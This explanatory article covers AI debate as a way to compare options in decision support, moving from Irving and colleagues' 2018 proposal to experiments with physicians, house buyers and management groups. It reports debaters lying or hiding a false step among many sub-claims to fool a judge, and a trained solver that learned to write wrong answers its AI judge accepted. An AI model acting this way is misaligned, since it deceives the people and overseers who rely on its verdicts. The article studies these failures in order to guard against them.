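# Using debate to compare and rank options in AI-assisted decisions

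## What it means to debate options before a judge

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), a debate is a procedure in which two debaters argue for rival answers to a question and a judge decides which made the better case. The debaters are usually AI systems but can be people. The judge can be one person, a panel or another AI model. Researchers first proposed the procedure as a way to train AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Someone choosing between several courses of action, or options, can also use it to hear the case for more than one before deciding.

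Computer programs called decision support systems have helped people with such choices since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how military versions generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. Often the system recommends one option to the person, perhaps with reasons. A common objection, which Wood and colleagues report, is automation bias, people's readiness to go along with a machine's output. Over-reliance occurs when a person follows output that is wrong.

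In a debate the person hears two options defended and attacked. Each debater opens with an answer, the two exchange statements for a limited number of turns, and the judge gives a verdict, with or without a stated confidence. The written record of what everyone said is the transcript. (Evaluative AI, a different kind of support, lays out evidence for and against each option and recommends none.)

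Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran consultancies with the same number of rounds as their debates and had the consultant argue for the true statement in one run and the false one in another. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) defines consultancy as having a consultant argue for a randomly chosen answer without an adversary. To the judge, this can look just like a recommendation, but a recommender puts forward the option it rates highest, while a consultant puts forward the one it was randomly assigned. So an experiment in which debate beats consultancy does not show that debate beats a good recommendation.

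### The proposal of 2018 and its holiday example

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a problem in training. People can often judge work that they could not do themselves: someone who cannot program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it did one. Some answers, however, have flaws too subtle for the judge to find. A second AI system could point the flaws out, but its criticisms may have flaws too, which the first system could point out in turn. Carried to its limit, this exchange is a debate. Irving and colleagues set it out in five steps:

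1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so that one agent gains exactly what the other loses, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge also needs to be told how to decide who wins, for example by picking the agent who said "the most useful true thing". Debate questions can be practical, such as whether to interview a job applicant called Eve.

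Their best-known example is also a choice between actions. Someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice, the first agent, says Alaska. That answer alone is hard for the judge to assess without knowing whether a better destination exists. Bob, the second agent, says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge now leans towards it. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

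By now the judge has favored Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again. In Irving and colleagues' design, the debate ends when one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty doesn't end the debate, because the judge felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

Bob's opening move does a good deal of the work. Suppose that the judge can correctly rank any two destinations placed side by side. If Alice opens with anything short of the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins. Alice can protect herself only by opening with the best. In symbols, with *q* for the question and *H* for the judge, Alice needs an opening *x* for which

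∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

holds: there is an *x* such that, whatever rival *y* Bob names, the judge sides with *x*. That is simply what it means for *x* to be the best option. A judge who worked through a hundred destinations by pairwise elimination would need 99 comparisons. Under perfect play one comparison is enough, because the threat of the other 98 has already disciplined Alice's choice.

This requires Bob to know of a better destination whenever there is one, and the judge to rank pairs correctly. The rankings also must not run in a circle, with Alaska over Bali, Bali over Hawaii and Hawaii over Alaska, because Bob could then answer any opening proposal with one the judge prefers. The judge in the example cannot rank Alaska and Bali at first sight, so the turns about the passport help with that one comparison.

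Longer debates add further quantifiers to the formula. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play before a fast and error-free judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single proposed answer, with no opponent to criticise it, reaches only NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be verified quickly. They present these results as analogies for debate before a human judge, who is not an error-free algorithm.

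### The claim about lying

Everything above assumes that the better case wins or, as Irving and colleagues put it, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that two well-trained agents will both settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can, since any lie would let the opponent win.

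"AI Safety via Debate" supports the idea with one small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Given six random pixels of the digit, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing honestly and the other for a false digit. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. This drop has some relevance to decisions, because a debater who must defend a named option is like the liar who had to commit in advance. Otherwise the experiment carries over poorly to choosing a holiday. A revealed pixel cannot be false and every image has a correct label, whereas debaters can make false claims about a holiday and the choice has no correct answer.

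The best developed objection to debate concerns obfuscated arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a debater can break a claim into many sub-claims, only one of which is false, without either side knowing which. The opponent can only guess, so with a hundred sub-claims an honest debater has a one in a hundred chance of finding the false one, which makes lying far easier than refuting. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a form of debate in which the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that certain stability assumptions hold. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with guarantees for the worst case instead of the average one. These mathematical results don't show how human judges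 will behave. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding moved human verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

A further difficulty in choosing between options, however skilled the debaters are, is that the central claim is about lies, and only part of a decision can be lied about. Whether expedited service takes two weeks is a factual question, but whether Bali is too hot depends on who is going. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) restrict their argument to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgements. Irving and colleagues left tests of value judgement to future work. Even if the central claim were secure for facts, it would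 cover only the factual part of a choice and leave the weighing to the judge.

### Why a debate follows one line of argument

Irving and colleagues deliberately leave several points out of the holiday debate, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasantly warm summers, and the fact that Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. If every statement had five sensible replies, four further statements could unfold in 5⁴, or 625, different ways, which is more than any judge will read. The judge instead reads one debate, in which each side has picked the reply it thinks strongest.

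A single debate is supposed to stand in for the other debates that could have taken place. Irving and colleagues compare it to a game of Go. An amateur who can count the final score can tell which of two professionals won, and a single game between strong players is some evidence about which opening moves were good. Under rules that follow from the same idea, one flaw is enough to defeat an argument, and an agent who changes course loses. If Alice, who proposed Alaska, had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should have won, since Bali had already beaten Alaska.

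*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) contains a fuller version of the example, with a partial tree of the debates that did not happen. Some branches concern jet lag and the cost of the flight, and one concerns a business call at an awkward hour on the first day. The judge sees only the exchange about passports and is meant to infer that none of these other arguments would have changed the result. The reliability of that inference depends on how well the debaters predict which arguments would win, and the answers get worse when they predict badly.

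Training a system requires only the verdict, but a person about to book a flight needs more. This person learns from the transcript that they should apply for a passport today, which is useful, but not what the trip will cost. Many choices also depend on several modest points taken together rather than on a single decisive one.

Irving and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which one debater summarizes all the considerations and the other may challenge any entry in the summary. This works when the considerations simply add up. If Alice scores Alaska at 3 for cost and 2 for scenery, Bob can dispute the 3, and everyone can see how the total changes. But if the beaches are worth something only when the weather stays good and the flight is short, correcting one entry changes the value of the others. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear whether the procedure gives the right result in general.

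### Debate for training and debate for deciding

The original proposal uses debate only during training. Training rewards the agents for winning debates, and afterwards the trained agent answers without one, which corresponds to stopping after step 2. In OpenAI's plain-language account from the same year, *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving describe debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals". Because human time is expensive, most of the verdicts can come from a proxy judge, a model trained to predict what a human judge would decide.

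Recent training experiments can do without a human. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini family on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both a solver and a critic before a weaker, unchanging AI judge. If the solver received a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. Without the critic, the solver gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, and accuracy with the critic held up over many more training steps. The debates served to improve the model, and nobody read them to make a decision.

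Debate for deciding leaves the model unchanged and is meant to help the reader. Carro and colleagues ran debates of this kind, although about facts rather than options. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no special training, argued for opposite statements about a scientific or technological development. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. People's accuracy in choosing between the statements rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% after.

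Arguments for using debate to train models do not automatically support using it to compare options. The hope that honesty wins depends on training that brings the debaters close to optimal play, and an untrained model told to defend Bali is nowhere near that. Buhl and colleagues also build their case for debate training around settings that can tolerate a small proportion of mistakes, with further training to keep that proportion low. Someone choosing a treatment or a house gets only one debate and one verdict, so a low average error rate does not help them if that verdict is wrong.

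Debates also differ in whether the debaters choose what to defend. Irving and colleagues let each agent choose its own answer, so neither has to lie and both may name the same destination. A debate for a decision-maker usually assigns the options, as Carro and colleagues assigned their statements. This ensures that the decision-maker hears a case for each option, but a debater has to defend the worse one, and the decision-maker never learns whether both debaters would have chosen Bali on their own.

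### Models that discuss until they agree

The word "debate" has another meaning in the technical literature. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a language model each answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds until they agree on an answer. No human judges the exchange, and no copy has a side to defend. The method raised accuracy on six benchmarks in the paper's tests.

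Later measurements are less encouraging. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), the accuracy of one group of small models on formal logic problems fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth, while on common-sense questions it rose from 82% to 83%. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven different models judge whether pieces of computer code were correct. On the 291 pieces he could follow through every round, the panel was unanimous 39.5% of the time when the models judged separately and 95.2% of the time after one round of discussion, but accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Asking the models to look again, without showing them any other opinion, was enough to produce 79.6% of the increase in unanimity.

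Before discussion, at least one model on Shu's panel dissented on two-thirds of the panel's errors. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous. The panel was checking code, where a test can settle who is right, and the result may differ for advice about actions. Still, it should worry anyone who would be reassured about a choice because a panel of models agreed on it. In a debate before a judge, the two sides stay opposed to the end, so the judge can still examine their disagreement.

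### What a debate makes visible

A debate is in some respects more transparent than a recommendation. Transparency can mean seeing the options, the reasons for and against them, or why the system itself favours one. A recommendation may show a single option, while a debate between two debaters shows two, with reasons on both sides. However, it shows only the reasons that come up in the line of argument the debaters chose to pursue.

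A debate can show nothing about the system's own preference. Carro and colleagues had the same model write the case for each statement, so neither case reveals which statement the model would have endorsed. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, each player reasoned privately before it spoke, and the judge saw only the response. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each agent access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works, which they thought would make intentional lies trivial to discover. But the judge would still depend on what the opposing agent reported.

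## Choosing between a recommendation, a list of evidence and a debate

Anyone who wants AI help with a decision must first choose what kind to ask for, and debate is only one option. In the earlier example of choosing between Alaska and Bali, a system could recommend Bali and give its reasons, or it could list the evidence for and against each destination without recommending either. It could also ask for the traveller's view, give its own and debate the differences. Or two AI systems could each argue for one destination, with the traveller as judge.

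Each of these requires quite different work from the traveller. With a recommendation, the traveller has to judge both whether Bali is a good idea and whether the system's reasoning is sound, as Miller (2023) points out in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, so it takes more work than it seems to. A list of evidence contains no advice to assess, but the traveller still has to trust the entries and do all the weighing. A discussion requires the traveller to have a view and defend it. The judge in a debate can start with no view, but usually has more to read, all of it written by debaters trying to win.

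Some professionals miss being able to challenge an assessment. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who work in or study medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One participant from the legal field complained about computed scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. An expert witness used to give that opinion, and the defence could cross-examine them. Discussing a decision with an AI system restores something like cross-examination. In a debate, the opposing debater does the questioning for the person judging the debate.

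### Miller's case against recommendations

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always says what the right decision is and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what the other person is thinking of doing, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative they raise, but never gives an answer. Miller argues that current decision support is designed to behave like Bluster.

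Miller objects that recommendations take control away from people, who cannot choose which options to hear about. He also argues that recommendations fit badly with how people decide. Drawing on studies of experts, he describes a cycle in which a person notices something that needs explaining, thinks of a few possible explanations, looks for evidence that supports or undermines each, and settles on one, perhaps provisionally. A recommendation gives people a conclusion before they have begun this cycle, and they then tend to fixate on the recommended option. Explanations do little to help, partly because many people don't engage with them and partly because the usual kind only justifies the recommendation. For example, a traveller who doubts a recommendation to visit Bali can ask why the system rejected Alaska, but won't be told what is good about Alaska.

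Miller calls Prudence's kind of help evaluative AI. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, summarise his example of skin cancer diagnosis. The system filters out unlikely conditions and sets out the evidence for and against each of the rest, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. The clinician then makes the diagnosis. Miller proposes this for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. But filtering out conditions is already a form of advice, and a clinician may never consider a diagnosis that the system has removed.

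Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people surveyed during a talk preferred Bluster. They were choosing between imaginary friends, though, so the vote is weak evidence, and people who have used both kinds of help are more divided. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people adjust an investment portfolio with two AI assistants. One recommended funds directly. The other asked for the person's own reasoning and inserted comments into it, which led to slightly better outcomes. But the direct recommendations gave people more new ideas with less effort, and overall preferences split evenly.

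### Experiments on evaluative AI

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people recruited online. Each person saw six features of a house, including its age and location, and said how likely its price was to be low, medium or high. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three price bands, also without a prediction.

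The evidence took the form of a weight for each feature. For a feature *x* and a hypothesis *h*, such as "the price is high", the weight of evidence is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The weight is positive when the feature is more common among high-priced houses than among the rest, and negative when it is less common. If the three price bands start out equally likely, the model can predict the band with the largest total weight. So the third group, which wasn't shown the model's prediction, could in principle have worked it out by adding up the weights.

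That greatly reduced over-reliance. The study was designed so that the model was wrong about six of the 12 houses. People who saw its prediction went along with it on 73.9% of those six, compared with 53.3% for people who saw evidence for every band. But under-reliance, the rejection of correct predictions, rose from 17.8% to 24.4%. It was 41.3% in the second group, whose members often couldn't tell what the evidence supported. The first and third groups both took about 18 minutes.

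Le and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the likelihood a person gave their answer and the result, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The evidence group averaged 0.267 and the recommendation group 0.290, a statistically significant difference. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that a person would always get by giving every answer a likelihood of 50%.

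The advantage of withholding the model's prediction depends on the model being poor, and this one is wrong half the time. If people over-relied and under-relied on a better model at the same rates, the correct predictions they rejected would outnumber the wrong ones they resisted once the model was right about 76% of the time. The break-even point could be lower, since someone who resists a wrong prediction may pick another wrong answer.

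Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied the model's accuracy directly in *Beyond Recommender*. They asked 140 people to sort short news items into business, entertainment and politics, which people get right about 80% of the time unaided. The model was right either 90% or 65% of the time. With the more accurate model, people did best when it recommended an answer. With the less accurate one, people who saw evidence for and against each category tended to do best, but their advantage was significant only over people given a devil's advocate, which argued against their first choice. Organisers therefore need to know whether the system is better than the person at the case in hand, but they often lack this information.

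A later experiment found no significant difference in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a certain theme, with AI help that was right 70% of the time. But recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before saying yes. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much as people with no help, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given only a recommendation. Requiring less evidence leads to more false alarms and fewer misses. That matters a good deal when deciding whether a suspect is guilty, and less when the two errors are equally bad.

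Evidence can also mislead people as thoroughly as a recommendation can. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, all the evidence pointed to a medium price and every participant chose medium, but the price was high. Showing people a second answer doesn't reliably protect them from a system's mistakes either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to a set of low-confidence questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

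There is less evidence about experts. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool of the kind Miller proposed, applied to skin cancer, but leaves a fuller evaluation with specialists to future work. Sporsem and colleagues followed a Norwegian project for 18 months while hospital clinicians tried a system that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. The clinicians came to trust its predictions once they could examine them in detail and compare them with their own assessments. The trial involved nine infants and three clinicians, and the clinicians' trust in the system does not show that they made better decisions.

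### Arguing out the differences, feature by feature

The house buyers and puzzle solvers could look at the evidence but had no way to answer it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system called Deliberative AI that people can argue with. A small statistical model makes the predictions, and a language model (GPT-3.5) carries on the conversation. The task was to predict whether a university would admit an applicant, given a profile with features such as grades, test scores and the strength of the recommendation letters. It goes as follows:

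1. The person sets a slider for each feature to show how far it raises or lowers the applicant's chances. The sliders add up to an overall prediction.
2. Only then does the system show its own prediction and its own value for each feature.
3. The system summarises where the two agree, ranks the disagreements, and asks the person to justify their view of the feature on which they differ most.
4. The person gives a reason or challenges the system's value. The system replies, using figures from its training data where it can, for instance on how a grade average compares with those of other applicants.
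5. The person can change their value, keep it or continue the argument. The system may adjust its own value too.
6. They move on to the next disagreement, or the person checks the overall prediction and submits it.

A formula determines how far the system moves. Let *A* be the system's value for a feature and *H* the person's, with *U* for the model's uncertainty and *S* for the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. The new value is

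[(1 − U) × A + S × H] / (1 − U + S)

Suppose the system counts an applicant's grades as −10 points and the person counts them as +10, with *U* at 0.2. An argument with a strength of 0.8 moves the system's figure to 0, halfway between the two. An argument with a strength of 0.4 moves it only to about −3.3. The language model scores the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, logic and evidence. The formula can only leave the system's figure unchanged or move it towards the person's, so a well-phrased but mistaken argument can make the system's advice worse.

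Ma and colleagues compared 48 people who used Deliberative AI with 51 who made a prediction and then saw a recommendation with reasons, and with 54 who worked alone. Accuracy was 59.8% with deliberation and 52.4% with the recommendation. They report no significant gain over working alone. Each person judged only four applicants, so the improvement over the recommendation is about 0.3 more correct judgments per person. The difference in over-reliance was larger, with 47% for deliberation and 65% for the recommendation, while under-reliance did not differ significantly. The study used borderline applicants on whom people and the model had disagreed in a pilot. People and the model each judged these applicants correctly only 50% to 60% of the time. With easier applicants, people and the AI might have little to discuss.

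Of the 48 people who deliberated, 43 felt that deliberating helped them make more informed decisions. But they trusted the system less than the recommendation group did (4.47 against 5.52 on a seven-point scale) and were less satisfied than people who worked alone. Their lower trust seems right, since the model did so poorly on these cases. The recommendation group was more confident than people who worked alone but no more accurate.

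### Physicians and opposing suggestions

Questions about house prices and admissions have a recorded answer. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) instead examines a choice between actions, and its results pose a problem for Miller's argument. Physicians treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI system found 100 similar past cases for each patient and used them to estimate the death rate under each treatment. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were on the whole associated with better outcomes than the original clinicians' decisions. The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, including those where the viable treatments differed widely.

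The experiment used six complex cases, and each of 228 US critical care physicians handled four to six of them. For each case, the physician chose a treatment for the next four hours from a list of 14 to 16. Physicians had AI advice on all but one of their cases. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one form of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider because of their low estimated mortality, or one to three options to avoid because of their high estimated mortality. Five sepsis specialists had rated every treatment beforehand, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case.

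| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with none. Physicians did significantly better when shown a recommended treatment than when shown options to avoid, but the difference between a recommended treatment and options to consider could be due to chance. They did notably well with the recommendation even though it was usually not the best treatment, and many of them adapted it. When the advice was poor, they chose a neighbouring treatment in 38.8% of decisions, such as the same fluids with a different use of vasopressors. Those choices were optimal far more often than choices further from the advice.

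Physicians who saw options to consider adapted less. They chose listed treatments more often than unaided physicians did, whether the list was good or bad. Only six of the 158 physicians who left comments, five of them in this group, described confusion or discomfort when the suggestions diverged. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." But a physician who has to work out why a system favours two different treatments has less attention left for the patient, which is also how Sivaraman and colleagues explain the result.

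### Opposing cases with replies

None of these experiments included a debate between AI systems, so any conclusions about debate are inferences. The physicians' complaint seems to count against debate, because the two sides in a debate make opposing recommendations with full confidence.

A list leaves the conflict unresolved, however, while debaters have to address it. The researchers searched for patients with borderline blood pressure and a history of heart failure who had recently received a lot of fluid. If the system listed "more fluid" and "start a vasopressor" for such a patient, with similar estimated risks, the physician would have no basis for choosing between them. In a debate, the side arguing for more fluid would have to address the history of heart failure, and the physician could judge the answer. The exchange about passports served the same purpose in the holiday example.

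The debate may not help. If the two treatments are about equal, both sides will have answers, and the physician will have spent more time and be no closer to a decision than with the list. The physicians in the study took a median of 106 seconds per case. The debates that Carro and colleagues ran could reach 600 words, which takes two and a half minutes just to read at 240 words a minute.

Adapting advice seems to have served the physicians best, and a debate may also make that harder. Each debater defends its option as it stands, and under Irving and colleagues' rules a debater that changes its position loses. If the best treatment is a modified version of one of the options, neither side has much reason to propose it. Deliberative AI handles this better because the person and the system can revise their views one feature at a time. An organiser who still prefers a debate can at least let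 the judge choose an option that nobody defended.

### When to hold a debate

Debate best suits decisions on which informed people disagree. Unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same sepsis case, which suggests that the options are contested. Another sign can be that the system's own estimates for several options are close. The sepsis system's record suggests that its recommendations also deserve less trust in such cases.

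If one option is clearly best, a debate wastes the judge's time and may do harm, because one debater has to make a weaker option look competitive. The news-sorting results with the 90% model suggest that a system with a good record on such cases should simply recommend the best option.

The judge also needs a way to check what the debaters claim. An opponent might have exposed the misleading evidence about the house, but the judge would still have had to decide whether the correction was true. A traveller can look up how long it takes to get a passport, and a physician can find a test result in the patient's record. When nobody can check the claims, the side that sounds better wins, and Liu and colleagues have shown that jargon and padding can sway the verdict. In that case, advice from a source with a known track record is safer than a debate between two sources without one.

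The choice also depends on how much time people have. A family choosing a mortgage can spend an evening on a debate, but a physician has no time for one when a patient's blood pressure is falling. For urgent decisions by experts, a single recommendation that they feel free to adapt seems better, though the sepsis experiment is not strong enough to settle this.

Often the organiser won't know beforehand which kind of case it is. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first, letting people open further options if they want them, and flagging complex cases. A debate could be one of those options. But this order is risky because Benk and Miller found that a recommendation lowered people's standard of evidence even when they could go on to explore alternatives. The organiser could ask for a provisional choice before showing any advice, as Deliberative AI does. Le and colleagues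 review earlier studies in which deciding first made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also made radiologists less likely to use advice that was more accurate than they were.

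## Getting the competing options onto the table

A debate can compare only the options that someone has named. If Hawaii would be the best holiday but nobody mentions it, a traveller can judge a debate between Alaska and Bali perfectly and still miss it. The traveller probably won't notice the omission from the transcript, because neither debater gains anything by bringing up a destination it isn't defending.

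Experimenters usually fix the options in advance. The physicians in the sepsis study chose from a list of treatments, and the people judging house prices from three price bands. Outside an experiment, someone has to find the options. The organiser can supply a list, each debater can propose an option of its own, or a critic can build an alternative to the current favourite.

### Who proposes the options

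A list from the organiser is quick to produce, and it works well when rules already limit the choice, as with a contract that four firms have bid for. But it leaves out whatever the organiser hasn't thought of or would rather not discuss. It can also look more varied than it is. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups chose between a safe option, a bold one and a middle option that the researchers had deliberately made unattractive. The researchers had good experimental reasons for this, but a manager can do the same thing to get a particular result.

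Letting the debaters propose the options makes them compete to find good ones. In Irving and colleagues' design, an opponent who knows of a better option will name it and win. But this depends on skilled debaters, and even a skilled debater looks for the option that is easiest to defend to the judge in a few hundred words. An option with six small advantages is hard to defend in that space, though it may be the best one for the person deciding. Two copies of the same model may also propose the same option. The organiser then has to ask one of them for another, and the debate compares the model's first choice with its second.

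When a critic has to propose an alternative, the favourite is always compared with at least one other option. But the favourite influences which alternative the critic proposes. A company that favours building a new factory at home will probably hear the case for building one abroad, and may never consider buying the parts from a supplier instead.

### Counter-plans and devil's advocates

Management researchers have studied critics of this last kind for decades. They wanted to improve on what they called the expert approach, in which staff analyse a problem and propose a strategy, and executives decide on that basis. This approach closely resembles getting a recommendation from an AI system.

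One alternative is dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions:

1. One side sets out a plan and lists the assumptions behind it.
2. The other side reverses those assumptions and designs the best plan it can for a world in which the reversed ones are true.
3. The two sides debate, and the decision-makers work out which assumptions they believe.
4. They choose one of the plans, or write a new one based on the assumptions they have accepted.

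Suppose a bakery wants to open a second shop across town. The plan assumes that customers want to see bread before they buy it and that rents will stay low. The counter-plan is to keep one kitchen and deliver, which is better if customers are happy to order bread unseen and rents are about to rise.

In the other method, devil's advocacy, someone criticizes the plan without proposing an alternative. A devil's advocate would point out that rents may rise and that a good shop manager is hard to find. The owner would then know the plan's weaknesses but have no new option to consider.

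Cosier, a management researcher, saw this as the fundamental difference between the two methods, and suggested that criticism alone might bring the same benefits. That may be true if the aim is to test a plan. But a judge choosing between options needs an alternative to compare the plan with, and a devil's advocate doesn't state one.

A counter-plan that reverses every assumption in the original plan can still miss the best option. A plan with five assumptions can be wrong about any combination of them, which gives 2⁵ − 1, or 31, ways to be wrong, and the counter-plan tests only the one in which all five are wrong. If the bakery is right about its customers and wrong only about rents, the best plan might be a weekly market stall, which neither side has proposed.

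### What the management experiments found

A typical experiment used a business case. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants received written or videotaped material in the style of the expert approach, devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, then wrote alternative strategies and recommendations for a company. Much of the other research used a more artificial task in which people learn to predict a result from several unreliable cues.

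Early results conflicted. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people received the material might affect the outcome, and they questioned how earlier experimenters had applied the two methods. That makes the results harder to use, because an experiment that compares a good counter-plan with a poor criticism is weak evidence about the methods themselves.

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods with consensus, in which the group looks for a decision its members can agree on. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, summarise the earlier research as showing that groups using either form of conflict make better strategic decisions than consensus groups. This may be because the methods make better use of members' abilities. In the 1989 study, groups that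 used conflict produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their members averaged individually.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found the same pattern among experienced middle managers doing repeated strategic planning exercises. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better decisions than consensus, with no difference between the two, but the managers accepted those decisions less readily. Both methods took less time with practice.

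Researchers argued for years about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry was better, and Schwenk (1989) pooled the existing studies in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* to resolve the dispute. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research has shown groups perform better with either method than with expert-based approaches without conflict.

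This evidence supports debating a choice between actions more directly than most of the AI experiments do, because the participants were choosing strategies instead of answering factual questions. But the critics were people, and in the business cases the decisions were judged only on paper, since nobody carried out the strategies.

The two methods did equally well, which seems to support Cosier's suggestion that a critic doesn't need a rival plan. But it would be wrong to apply that suggestion to every debate.

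The managers and students in these experiments could answer a criticism by writing a better plan. A judge who can only pick a winner cannot write one, so someone else has to supply a competing plan before the debate begins.

The drop in acceptance matters when other people have to carry out the decision. It hardly matters to a person choosing a holiday alone.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe further weaknesses of assigned critics. These critics often don't hold the view they argue for, risk being shunned when they challenge powerful colleagues, and cannot accurately represent objections that others have kept to themselves. An assigned critic has to guess at reasons that someone who sincerely prefers the delivery plan may already know, such as requests from customers.

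### Language models as critics in groups

A language model playing devil's advocate has no standing in the group to lose, but its objections are no more sincere than those of a person playing the part. In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tried a model in this role in AI-assisted group decisions. Later experiments have tested the idea on groups with unequal power and on groups whose members have different information.

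Lee and colleagues studied unequal power with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups of four. Each group had three "seniors", whose instructions favoured the safe option, and one "junior", whose instructions favoured the bold one. The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. Every group spent 20 minutes choosing an employee to promote and another 20 choosing a contractor, with AI support for one of the two decisions.

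In all groups, a model (GPT-4o) posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages. In half of them, the junior could also privately send the model objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The researchers hoped this would let juniors dissent safely.

| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments plus relayed objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
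| Feeling safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |

Relaying the objections through the AI backfired. Seniors often disregarded the AI, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors lost nothing when the group dismissed the model's own arguments, but those who used the relay sometimes watched the group dismiss arguments that were secretly theirs. They also described the extra work of following the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI.

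The counterarguments made juniors more satisfied, but the groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, so there is little sign that the counterarguments made the groups more likely to choose the bold option. Only 12 juniors used each version of the system.

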